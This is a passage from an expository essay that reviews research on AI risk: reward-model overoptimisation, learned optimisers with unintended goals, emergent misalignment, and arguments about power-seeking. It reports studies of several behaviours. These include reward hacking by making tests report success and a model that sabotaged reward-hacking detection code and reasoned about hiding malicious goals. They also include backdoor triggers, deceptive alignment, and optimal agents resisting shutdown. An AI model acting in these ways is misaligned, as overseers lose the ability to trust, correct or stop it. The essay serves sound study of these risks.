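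Independent, normally distributed errors could not have caused the fall, because a higher score would then always predict a higher true value. The most likely explanation is that optimisation led the chatbot to write answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy might keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length had stopped improving them.

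Proxies with more weights or more training data withstood optimisation better. The chatbot's size mattered surprisingly little. One with 6 billion weights gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold rating peaked after nearly the same drift. The comparison covered only two sizes, so it is weak evidence about much larger systems. Gao and colleagues also warned that their chatbots were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for systems that could.

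### Larger models and newer rewards

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too.

Many developers now use *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports an experiment with medical questions in which the score standing in for true quality peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%. On science questions, the score standing in for true quality fell by 22 percentage points. Explicit criteria made the proxy easier for people to read but did not stop training from exploiting it.

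The effect of scale depends on what gets larger. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews the evidence and reports that larger reward models give better results, and that a chatbot with 6.9 billion weights was less affected by overoptimisation than one with 1 billion. It also reports that more capable agents often exploit flawed rewards. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text for reward hacking, which is scoring well on a proxy in ways its designers did not want. Larger models and better rewards both reduced it. But even the best combination, a model of 32 billion weights with an improved reward and clean data, had a reward-hacking rate of 11.9%.

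More feedback also helps, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a gold model of 70 billion weights and up to 300,000 comparisons. The greatest achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, doubling the gain means raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, so a developer who had used 1,000 would need a trillion. The best amount of optimisation, measured by KL divergence, grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. Optimising further risks exploiting the proxy's errors, while stopping sooner forgoes some of the gain the comparisons make possible.

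According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a proxy's accuracy among the best answers may matter more than its average accuracy. This fits the simple model above, where a search selects from the highest-scoring answers, so the errors among those answers determine the result. A proxy could agree with people on almost every ordinary answer and still be inaccurate on the few that a strong search would select.

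*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the studies use different tasks, judges and measures, so they are better evidence for shared mechanisms than for one universal curve. They also measure declines in the quality of answers rather than disasters. The experiments make it likely that strong optimisation of an imperfect proxy will at some point do harm by the designers' own standards, but they don't show how severe that harm would be in a far more powerful system.

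### What opacity adds

None of these results depends on opacity. The town's planner, like Glass, the imaginary transparent system with a slightly wrong goal, would do damage even if everyone understood it. But its makers could have read its goal beforehand and corrected it. Nobody can read a learned reward model that way, because it is itself a neural network. The proxy is therefore about as opaque as the system that optimises it, and its makers cannot list the cases it gets wrong.

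They also cannot tell from the proxy when the peak has passed, because the score keeps rising. Opacity is only part of the reason, since finding the peak requires measuring true value, which would be hard even if the system were transparent. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues could find it because a gold model rated the answers, but a company has to rely on human judges, who may miss bad answers. If the system were transparent, its makers could at least see how it earns its score. For example, if a coding system had started to pass its tests by altering them, they could discover this without judging every program it wrote.

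In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that a trained system never exactly satisfies its formal objective, because its makers have limited data, networks and computing power. The objective also never exactly captures what the makers want. What the system optimises therefore always differs from the true goal, and whether this merely reduces the benefit or does harm depends on how the extremes of what it optimises compare with those of the true goal. Since nobody can write the true goal down, nobody can make that comparison or know beforehand when further optimisation will start to do harm. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, and say that without a principled limit on optimisation, developers risk an irreversible loss of control.

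Maier and colleagues' point about the breaking point is well supported, and it agrees with the narrow claim that makers cannot rule out harmful faults beforehand. It is less clear that harm is the default, because being unable to show that an error is harmless does not show that it is harmful. They reason that the gap between a proxy and the real goal can grow in any of the many directions the proxy leaves free, which is a good reason to worry. But the theorems they cite cover only particular families of distributions, and the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured showed little sign of heavy tails. Without knowing the breaking point, makers could also set the proposed limit too loosely to help, or so tightly that they give up most of the benefit.

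### Whether it is enough to stop early

One reply is that developers can optimise less. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information about people's preferences can be built so that a suitably limited amount of optimisation is better than none. They call this Goldilocks' Law. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalising drift had much the same effect on the gold rating as stopping early.

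Developers also do not need to know in advance where quality will peak if they can tell when it has started to fall. They can save copies of a model during training, check each one with a judge that played no part in the reward, and go back to an earlier copy if quality has dropped. They can also give less weight to a doubtful proxy, as *STAR-GRPO* (2026) did with proxy scores that a second check did not support. Its model scored 0.317 with an independent judge, compared with 0.271 for the standard method. Its proxy score was slightly lower than the standard method's.

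Another option is to keep correcting the proxy. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a newly trained reward model for each, adds

β d log k

to the final gold rating. The logarithm means that each extra round helps less than the one before, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates can keep utility rising in their model as well, provided that the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. They note that it must not hinder people's attempts to change its proxy.

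These precautions work well when mistakes are visible and reversible, as they usually are when a chatbot gives worse answers. They are less dependable when the independent judge misses the same errors as the proxy, which is likely if both are language models that learned from similar data. Much of the promise of very capable AI is that it could find solutions people would not have found. A developer who limits the search gives up some of those solutions, and a competitor who does not limit it may find them.

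Early stopping also doesn't limit how hard the finished system later searches for ways to reach a goal, because it applies only to training. A developer could stop training well before the peak and still have produced a learned optimiser whose own goal is slightly wrong. Once deployed, that system could pursue its goal as hard as its abilities and resources allowed, and restoring a saved copy would not undo what it had done.

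## Whether training produces systems with unintended goals

A system can do harm without having a goal. For example, a chemical plant can explode because its controller opened the wrong valve at random. But the broad claim that catastrophe is likely depends on a trained system competently pursuing something its makers did not intend, and continuing when they try to stop it. Researchers have a theory of how training could produce such a system, and they have tested parts of the theory on real networks.

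### How a trained system could acquire a goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well by an objective it explicitly represents. The definition concerns how a system works, regardless of what it achieves.

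The *base objective* is the score that training pushes up, and programmers choose it. A learned optimiser also has an internal goal by which it ranks its own options, and nobody chooses that directly. The account of how the two can come apart has five steps:

1. Training keeps changes to the weights that raise the base objective.
2. On some tasks, a network that searches for good actions scores higher than one that relies on fixed habits, so training may produce a network that searches.
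3. A search needs a way to rank its options, so the network acquires an internal goal.
4. Several internal goals can produce the same high-scoring behaviour on the training examples, and the score does not favour the intended one.
5. In new situations those goals recommend different actions, and the system follows the one it has.

A toy model shows when search would pay. Suppose that training can apply P bits of selection, and that the system will face N kinds of situation, each needing a different strategy. Training spends f(x) of its bits on giving the network a search ability worth x bits, and the rest on habits. The selection available in each situation is then

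(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Training that builds habits must be divided among all the kinds of situation a network faces, whereas the network can use its full search ability in each one. If each bit of search ability takes ten bits of training, search is worthwhile only when there are more than ten kinds of situation. Noughts and crosses needs no search, because a few simple rules are enough to play it perfectly. Search is more likely to be worthwhile for an assistant that must deal with almost anything. Hubinger and colleagues admit that this model makes many questionable assumptions.

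An agent trained to find the door in a maze could learn an unintended goal. If every door in training is red, "reach the door" and "reach something red" earn the same score. The two goals lead to different behaviour only when the agent enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. An agent with the second goal would still navigate efficiently, but it would go to a red object instead of the door.

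A cleaning robot could also behave well while pursuing an unintended goal. A robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible will clean well until it discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. One whose goal is to have dust in its vacuum cleaner will do its job until it discovers that it can vacuum up the soil in a potted plant. A third, whose goal is for as little stuff as possible to exist, behaves well only because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt, so it would behave worse if it learned enough physics to correct that belief.

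Training might favour such stand-ins over the intended goal because they require less work. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To avoid stubbing its toe, the child would have to work out that an injury slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, which takes longer than simply disliking pain. They also describe a more dangerous possibility, *deceptive alignment*, in which a system understands the base objective and pursues it only as a means to some other goal.

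All of this was theory in 2019. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the systems of the time certainly did not produce dangerous learned optimisers, and that it was unknown whether future systems would. They also assumed that a system which searches will have a coherent goal, and said that this assumption needed more work.

### Networks that look ahead

The theory requires that ordinary training can produce something like search, and there is now good evidence from games that it can. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a program that normally combines a neural network with a search routine that programmers wrote. They examined the network alone, which receives one position and assigns a probability to each legal move. The test puzzles were about 22,500 hard ones that this network solved and a weaker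 network did not.

Leela's network keeps separate internal activity for each square of the board, so the researchers could interfere with one square at a time. They replaced a square's activity in the original position with its activity from a slightly altered one. The important squares included the one where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. Interfering there reduced the probability the network assigned to the correct first move, by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%.

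The researchers also found a route by which information about that later move reached the earlier one. The network has about 1.5 million values that control how much each square draws on the others. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single one of these to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. A simple program that read the network's internal activity predicted the player's following move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of program was only 15% accurate on a network with random weights, so it was not working out the moves itself.

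These results show the network looking ahead along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines, as a full search would. They also deliberately chose puzzles where looking ahead was likely to help.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found something closer to search in an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle game, players push boxes onto targets, and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The agent had no built-in planning routine or simulator of the game. Bush and colleagues counted the agent as planning if it formed possible sequences of actions, evaluated them by their predicted consequences, and acted on the result.

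Researchers trained simple classifiers to read, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the readings usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent appeared to build these routes from both ends at once and to replace a route if it was blocked. Its plans improved when the researchers made it stand still for five steps before moving.

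Bush and colleagues then changed the plans. They built levels with a short and a long route, and added patterns representing the long route to the agent's internal activity. Doing this in the last of the network's three layers made the agent walk the long route in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random patterns of similar strength. For routes along which the agent pushed a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The plans therefore helped cause the behaviour. They note that it remains unknown whether agents in general learn to plan in environments in general.

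Language models also plan ahead, at least a little. In March 2025, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* described a test in which its model Claude had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, Claude had already selected "rabbit" by the break between the lines and wrote the second line to end with it, although the researchers had guessed that it wrote word by word without much forethought. When they suppressed the internal pattern for "rabbit", Claude ended the line with "habit". In the online discussion of this work, one of the researchers noted that to answer "An astronomer" rather than "A astronomer", a model must already have settled on a word that starts with a vowel. Even training only to predict the next word therefore rewards some planning.

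### Why a plan is not a lasting goal

Claude's plan for the couplet lasts one line, the Sokoban agent's plan lasts until the boxes are in place, and Leela's network starts afresh with every position. The pessimists worry about a goal that persists across tasks, so that a system might give a good answer today in order to get something else next month. None of these experiments tested for such a goal. They do show that training can produce more than collections of habits, which removes one reason for dismissing the idea.

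A network can also compute a plan and then output a move that doesn't follow it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would have chosen after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer had the winning move but the final output was a different one. Nearly half of these puzzles led to checkmate. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found was still working normally, but the late layers increasingly favoured safe play, and the winning moves were mostly sacrifices. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's internal activity away from safe play, it output the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

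The chess engine Leela's network contains a look-ahead mechanism and a set of heuristics that favour cautious moves, and either can determine the move. This complicates the picture of a learned optimiser as a search process directed at a goal. A network might likewise contain a harmful plan that never affects its behaviour. But someone who had found only Leela's look-ahead mechanism would have predicted the wrong move in thousands of positions, so developers who only partly understand a system can be misled about how it will behave.

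### Small agents that learned the wrong goal

Experimenters have produced the maze failure many times in simple games. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent often avoided the obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin and stopped at the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in even a few per cent of the training levels made the failure much less common.

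Thorstad (2026) recounts two more cases in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. In another of Langosco's experiments, an agent had learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. An agent that Shah and colleagues trained to harvest trees learned to chop as fast as it could where trees were abundant, and in new surroundings it cut down the forest.

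These agents were competent and their behaviour had the wrong target, so goal misgeneralisation certainly happens. It is less certain that they had internal goals in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. An agent that runs to the right might represent the end of the level as something to reach, or it might have learned a habit of pressing one button. Researchers cannot tell which from the games alone. The difference matters for a powerful system, because a system with a goal would look for another way to reach it if someone blocked the first, while a system with only a habit would fail.

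### Narrow training with broad effects

The game agents were tiny and were trained in only one kind of environment. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a stranger failure, which they called *emergent misalignment*, in a broadly trained language model. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including some claiming that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

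Two comparison models helped to explain the result. One was trained on secure code, and the other on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had requested it for a security class. Neither changed in this way, so insecure code alone was not enough. The examples had to imply that the assistant was harming someone who trusted it, and the model seems to have learned to be that sort of assistant in general. Betley's team also trained a version on examples in which the insecure code appeared only after a trigger phrase. That model gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

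Betley and colleagues had written the bad examples on purpose. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a similar change could follow from reward hacking, which developers do not intend. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's training that were open to such cheating. One trick was to make the testing program quit early and report success.

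At about the same point that the model learned to cheat, it began misbehaving in other ways that no reward had encouraged. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the project in 12% of attempts. When asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding malicious ones roughly half the time. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but much of the misbehaviour remained in longer tasks where it acted on its own.

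Both versions have remedies. OpenAI found that a few hundred harmless examples could restore good behaviour in a model with emergent misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that preventing the cheating helped, as did more varied safety training. Their most surprising remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model then cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90%. Like the class on security, the instruction changed what the same actions implied about the assistant.

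These experiments are much better evidence of unintended motives than the game agents, because they involve large models and traits that nobody rewarded. They support the narrow claim well, since developers knew exactly which examples they had used and still could not have predicted from them how the model would turn out. They support the broad claim less well, because the bad behaviour appeared in a minority of attempts in most tests, MacDiarmid's team had supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, and simple remedies worked once people knew what to fix. A model that gives a cruel answer one time in five is also not obviously pursuing a goal across conversations.

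### Whether evolution is a good model of training

Pessimists often argue from natural selection, the one search process known to have produced general intelligence. It favoured organisms that passed on their genes, but it produced people, who plan very well and often use that ability against this end, for instance by choosing to have no children. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce a similar mismatch, giving a mature AI preferences that are "practically impossible to predict".

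Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution and gradient descent work on different things. Selection can change only the genome, which holds very little information compared with the brain and nothing that the animal learns in its lifetime, while gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network that produces the behaviour. They compare evolution to tuning a learning procedure that then trains its own network, a process they would expect to give surprising results. They think gradient descent is more like the way a brain learns. For example, a child who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to agree.

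Evolution and deep learning do differ, as Hubinger and colleagues noted in 2019. Natural selection shaped brains only indirectly, through DNA, which they called an "information funnel". This funnel favoured compact solutions, such as a general ability to plan. It also made genetic fitness hard to instil as a goal, because early humans could not observe genes and would have needed an inborn theory of them. Deep learning has no such funnel. Hubinger and colleagues offered evolution only as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that an optimisation process can produce a system whose goals differ from the one it was selected for.

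But being able to adjust every weight does not guarantee control over the system's goal. Another of their examples is a button that turns on a lamp ten seconds later. Suppose that the base objective rewards only the light, and that nothing else can switch on the lamp. A system whose goal is light and one whose goal is pressing buttons will both press the button as often as they can. Gradient descent can make very fine adjustments to each system's weights, but only to improve the score, and both systems already have the highest possible score. Developers could tell the systems apart by observing them when the button does not work, or by reading the goal from the weights if they had a way to do so.

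Emergent misalignment also makes the example of the child less reassuring. GPT-4o picked up the values that its new examples implied, much as the child would. But those values went far beyond what the examples showed, and researchers needed a set of comparison models to find out which feature of the examples was responsible. Even if "you get what you train for" is true, it may be of little use to developers who do not know what they are training for.

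### Counting the possible goals

Hubinger and colleagues argue that when the training data cannot distinguish between a wide variety of goals, most learned optimisers that perform well will have a goal other than the base objective, because the base objective is only one of the many goals that fit. Others have applied the same reasoning to deception. They argue that a system that wants almost anything in the long run has a reason to behave well in training, and that vastly more such systems are possible than systems that simply want to do what people ask.

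Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked this reasoning in 2024, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Their main reply is that it would also prove that neural networks cannot learn. Suppose that a network must label items that have 20 yes-or-no features. There are 2²⁰ possible items, or about a million. After 10,000 labelled examples, more than

2^1,000,000

labelling rules still fit everything that the network has seen, and nearly all of them do no better than a coin toss on the rest. By counting, the network should fail on new items. In practice, networks often do well when there is a pattern to find, because training strongly favours some rules over others.

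The reply succeeds against arguments that only count possibilities, because predicting what will happen also requires estimating how likely training is to reach each one. Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a separate place for a goal, which training must fill with one item from a long list. Leela's network, which mixes look-ahead with cautious habits, gives some support to this doubt.

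Networks generalise well because training tends to find simple rules, but this does not show that the intended goal is likely. Hubinger and colleagues start from the same fact and argue that, among the many unintended goals, several will usually be simpler than the intended one. For example, "go to the right" is simpler than "find the coin". The disagreement is therefore about which goals are simple for a particular network. A game agent starts training with no information about what a coin is for. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want, so "do what the user means" may be quite simple for it to learn. That text also describes treacherous assistants, which would explain why 6,000 examples of bad code were enough to produce one. Nobody can yet calculate from the training data which goals will be simple for a model, so researchers have to train it to find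 out.

### Errors that follow no goal

If training tended to produce learned optimisers with the wrong goal, their mistakes ought to point in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether they do. They asked models the same question at least 30 times and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far a model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance measures how much its behaviour changes between attempts. A model that picks the same wrong option every time has only bias, while one that picks a different option each time has mostly variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of a model's error that comes from variance its *incoherence*, which runs from 0 to 1.

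The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about safety. In every setting, errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. The researchers also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same task, in case the pattern only reflected the difficulty of long tasks. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, although their average scores were similar.

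Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions and, less clearly, more random on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of several sizes to imitate, step by step, a hand-written optimiser descending towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance. They learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently, which is the opposite of competently pursuing the wrong goal.

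Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI on complex tasks will more often cause something like an industrial accident than consistently pursue a misaligned goal. They add that language models have to learn to act as optimisers, and that there is no reason to expect this to be easier to learn than other properties. If they are right, the second step in Hubinger and colleagues' account, from useful search to a system that really optimises, is harder than pessimists assume.

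The measure has a weakness when failures are rare. For the programming tasks, Hägele and colleagues scored each test as passed or failed and took the squared distance from a pass. Consider a single test that the model passes with probability p. The error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the incoherence is

p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p.

Variation between a model's attempts does not show that individual attempts lack a purpose. On this measure, a model that passes 95% of the time is 95% incoherent, whatever it does in the other 5%. Even if it deliberately sabotaged the work in those failed attempts, as MacDiarmid's model did in about one attempt in eight, the measure would still attribute most of the error to randomness.

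Averaging E independent answers divides the variance (random error) by E but leaves the bias (consistent error) unchanged, as Hägele and colleagues confirmed with up to 32 answers. If a model's error is 9 parts variance and 1 part bias, averaging nine answers reduces the total from 10 parts to 2, half of which is bias. Customers will pay for reliable systems, so developers have a strong reason to remove random errors, and consistent errors will make up a growing share of those that remain. Averaging is harder for a system that acts in the world, because it cannot take back a payment and try again.

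Hägele and colleagues also caution that their tasks had clear right answers, so the training objective was close to what people wanted. They worry that where the two differ, the mismatch would come to account for most of the error as models become more capable. Their results count against the idea that powerful systems will drift towards strange goals by themselves, but do not rule out a system that accurately learns a bad proxy.

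### Whether broad training narrows the problem

Thorstad accepts that goals will misgeneralise to some degree, but thinks the degree matters more than pessimists allow. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. To threaten humanity, it would have to care so little about people, or so much about something else, that it would accept humans permanently losing control to get what it wanted. He argues that the known cases fall far short of this, and that many of them depend on very simple systems.

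He thinks the range of likely misgeneralisations narrows as systems become more capable and train in more varied situations, much as it does in people. An agent that has seen only keys and chests may come to value keys for their own sake, but a model that has read about nearly every area of human knowledge can explain why that would be silly. When he asked GPT-4o, it said it would not hoard keys. He also asked whether, if it were a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons.

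The CoinRun result supports him, since a little variety in training greatly reduced the failure. The conversations with GPT-4o are weaker evidence, because a system can identify what people want without being disposed to do it. Betley and colleagues turned GPT-4o, the same model that gave correct answers about tumours, into one that sometimes recommended enslaving humanity. Broad training had presumably made the crude failure with the keys less likely, but also made possible a new failure that depended on what the model had learned about human malice.

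Thorstad can fairly answer that somebody had to train GPT-4o on bad examples first. His argument is a good reason to doubt that a broadly trained system would end up with a bizarre goal by accident. It is less reassuring about a system whose training repeatedly rewards something bad, as happens when reward hacking goes unnoticed.

### Systems that only imitate

Some of the danger may depend on the method of training. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter defend systems that learn only to do what a human would do, although they regard some other kinds of AI as a real threat. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would allow everyone to die if they did. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, and training strongly discourages terrible imitations.

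Their opponents suggest that part of the imitator might have a different goal. According to an argument that Cohen and Hutter trace to Yudkowsky, a system must decide what to think about to predict people accurately. A part of the system that made those decisions would have the goal of predicting well, and might seize the world's resources to predict better.

Cohen and Hutter answer that such a part would have no reason to believe it could affect the world. Its choices would have affected only a calculation inside a computer, and its job would end once the prediction was made. To plan a takeover, it would need a theory of how its choices could change things outside that calculation, and it would never have observed such a change. The theory that its choices affect only the calculation is simpler and fits all its experience. This seems a strong reply for a system that only predicts. It weakens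 once people connect the predictions to tools and train the system further on the results, because the outside effects then become part of its experience.

The basic argument also depends on whom the system imitates and the circumstances in which it operates. Betley's model learned by imitating an assistant that betrayed its users. Even a faithful copy of a decent person could behave differently from the original if it ran a thousand times faster alongside a million other copies, since no human has been in that position. Lack of opportunity may be part of the reason nobody has ever taken over the world.

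Even so, Cohen and Hutter are right that imitation keeps a system close to behaviour that people have seen and survived, whereas reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, including methods no human would have tried. Today's chatbots go through both kinds of training, and MacDiarmid's model learned to cheat during reinforcement learning.

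## Whether a capable optimiser seeks power whatever its goal

Pessimists usually rely on *instrumental convergence* to argue that a learned optimiser with an unintended goal could threaten humanity. This is the thesis that some means, such as resources and continued operation, help with almost any goal, so capable agents will widely pursue them. Pessimists need the thesis because most unintended goals sound harmless. An agent that heads for red objects instead of doors, or scatters dust so that it can sweep again, seems only a nuisance. If the thesis is true, the danger hardly depends on which wrong goal a system has.

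### The thesis and its place in the argument

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Even a system with a harmless goal might therefore do harm. In a 2012 passage that Thorstad quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition of a convergent means, which is one that would raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He concluded that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such means.

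*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) lists the means Bostrom had in mind: staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources. All of them increase an agent's power to achieve its goals. Simple systems already learn to acquire useful resources. When OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play simulated hide and seek, the reward depended only on who could see whom. Both teams nonetheless learned to take control of blocks and ramps, and the hiders locked ramps away to keep the seekers from using them.

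Carlsmith uses instrumental convergence in an argument with six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan towards objectives, understand what power over people would achieve, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
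3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and on a large scale, causing, say, over $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

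Instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth premises. If power helps with nearly every goal, a small error in a system's goal is enough to give it a reason to seek power, and useful goals that give no such reason will be hard to find. In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. Both figures are far below the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares, who have much the same worry.

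Carlsmith regards instrumental convergence as an empirical claim with possible exceptions. He imagines a system that controls a power grid and has a faulty objective, which leads it to supply one town and neglect another during storms. The system does harm without trying to keep control of the grid or take over more computers. It might plan cleverly and still never consider doing either, perhaps because training had discouraged every visible attempt. Carlsmith thinks this would be hard to arrange, because the system would have to understand what power could do for its objective but consistently pass over plans that used it.

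### A theorem about keeping options open

Alexander Turner and colleagues stated the thesis mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), published at a conference in 2021.

An agent first chooses whether to switch itself off or continue. If it switches off, there is one outcome, O. If it continues, it can then pick any of three outcomes, A, B or C. Nobody knows what the agent wants, so we draw the values of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. The agent should switch off only if O has the highest value of the four. Each outcome is equally likely to come top, so this happens in one draw out of four, and continuing is optimal in the other three. With n outcomes available after continuing, the chance that continuing is optimal is

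n / (n + 1),

which is 99% when n is 99. No one has assumed that the agent values survival. It continues because most of the things it might want lie on that side of the choice.

Turner and colleagues define power as, roughly, how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over the goals it might have. If the values in the example lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, the best of k outcomes is worth k/(k + 1) on average. Continuing therefore leads to a position worth 3/4, and switching off to one worth 1/2. The full definition, for an agent that collects rewards over time, is

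Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards, and E is the average over possible goals. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the reward the agent can still influence, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1.

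The general theorem relies on symmetry between goals, so it does not require independent draws. In the example, continuing is optimal in 18 of the 24 ways to assign the values 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the four outcomes. Turner and colleagues proved that a similar result holds whenever the futures open after one action include a relabelled copy of the futures open after another, provided that no third action leads to either set. For any belief about the agent's goal, at least as many relabelled versions of that belief favour the action with more options as favour the other.

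The proof assumes that the agent chooses optimally, that the world has a finite number of states, and that the goal assigns a reward to each state. In most applications, shutdown is a single state that the agent cannot leave, so it is the best outcome for few goals. Turner and colleagues concluded that optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjectured that agents who care about the distant future would tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

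The claim that capable optimisers tend to seek power is not true by definition, even if power is defined as the ability to get what one wants. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a counterexample in which the action that leads to more power (3/4 rather than 2/3) is optimal only a third of the time. A road map with the same numbers shows how this can happen. The north road leads to a junction from which a traveller can reach any of three towns, while the north-east road runs straight to two of them. The junction offers more choice, but a traveller who dislikes even a short delay should go there only if the best town is the one that the north-east road misses.

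### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad objects that Bostrom's definition conflates two claims of very different strength, and that the argument for existential risk needs a third claim stronger than both. A comparison with money shows how much harder the stronger claims are to establish.

| Claim | The same claim about people and money | Support from Turner and colleagues' theorem |
|---|---|---|
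| Power would help with many goals | Money would help most people | Good, if power means keeping options open |
| Agents will pursue power | Most people work for pay, but few would rob a bank | Only for optimal agents whose goals resemble a symmetrical draw |
| Agents will pursue power to a catastrophic degree | Hardly anyone tries to rule the world | None without further premises |

Thorstad writes that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He could use the money, but he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI with several goals might likewise see that power would serve one of them and still not seek it because doing so would harm the others. Anyone defending the strongest version of the claim that AI systems would seek power has to show that they would do so despite such conflicts, even if it meant permanently disempowering humanity.

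Carlsmith had anticipated part of this objection. He grants that people do not seem especially hungry for power, but thinks this has a lot to do with their circumstances. Most people have about the same abilities as their neighbours, and laws and rivals make power hard to get. He notes that hardly anyone devotes their life to founding a billion-dollar company, but most people would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. If it is mainly values that restrain people, an AI with roughly human values would remain restrained when it became strong. But if the restraint comes mainly from circumstances, such an AI might seek power once it was strong, and its makers could learn little from how well it behaved while it was weak.

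Examples of small steps towards power are much easier to find than examples of large ones. OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment in July 2026, which is one of Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking. But an agent can seek more access to finish a task without seeking to control the world.

### What the counting leaves out

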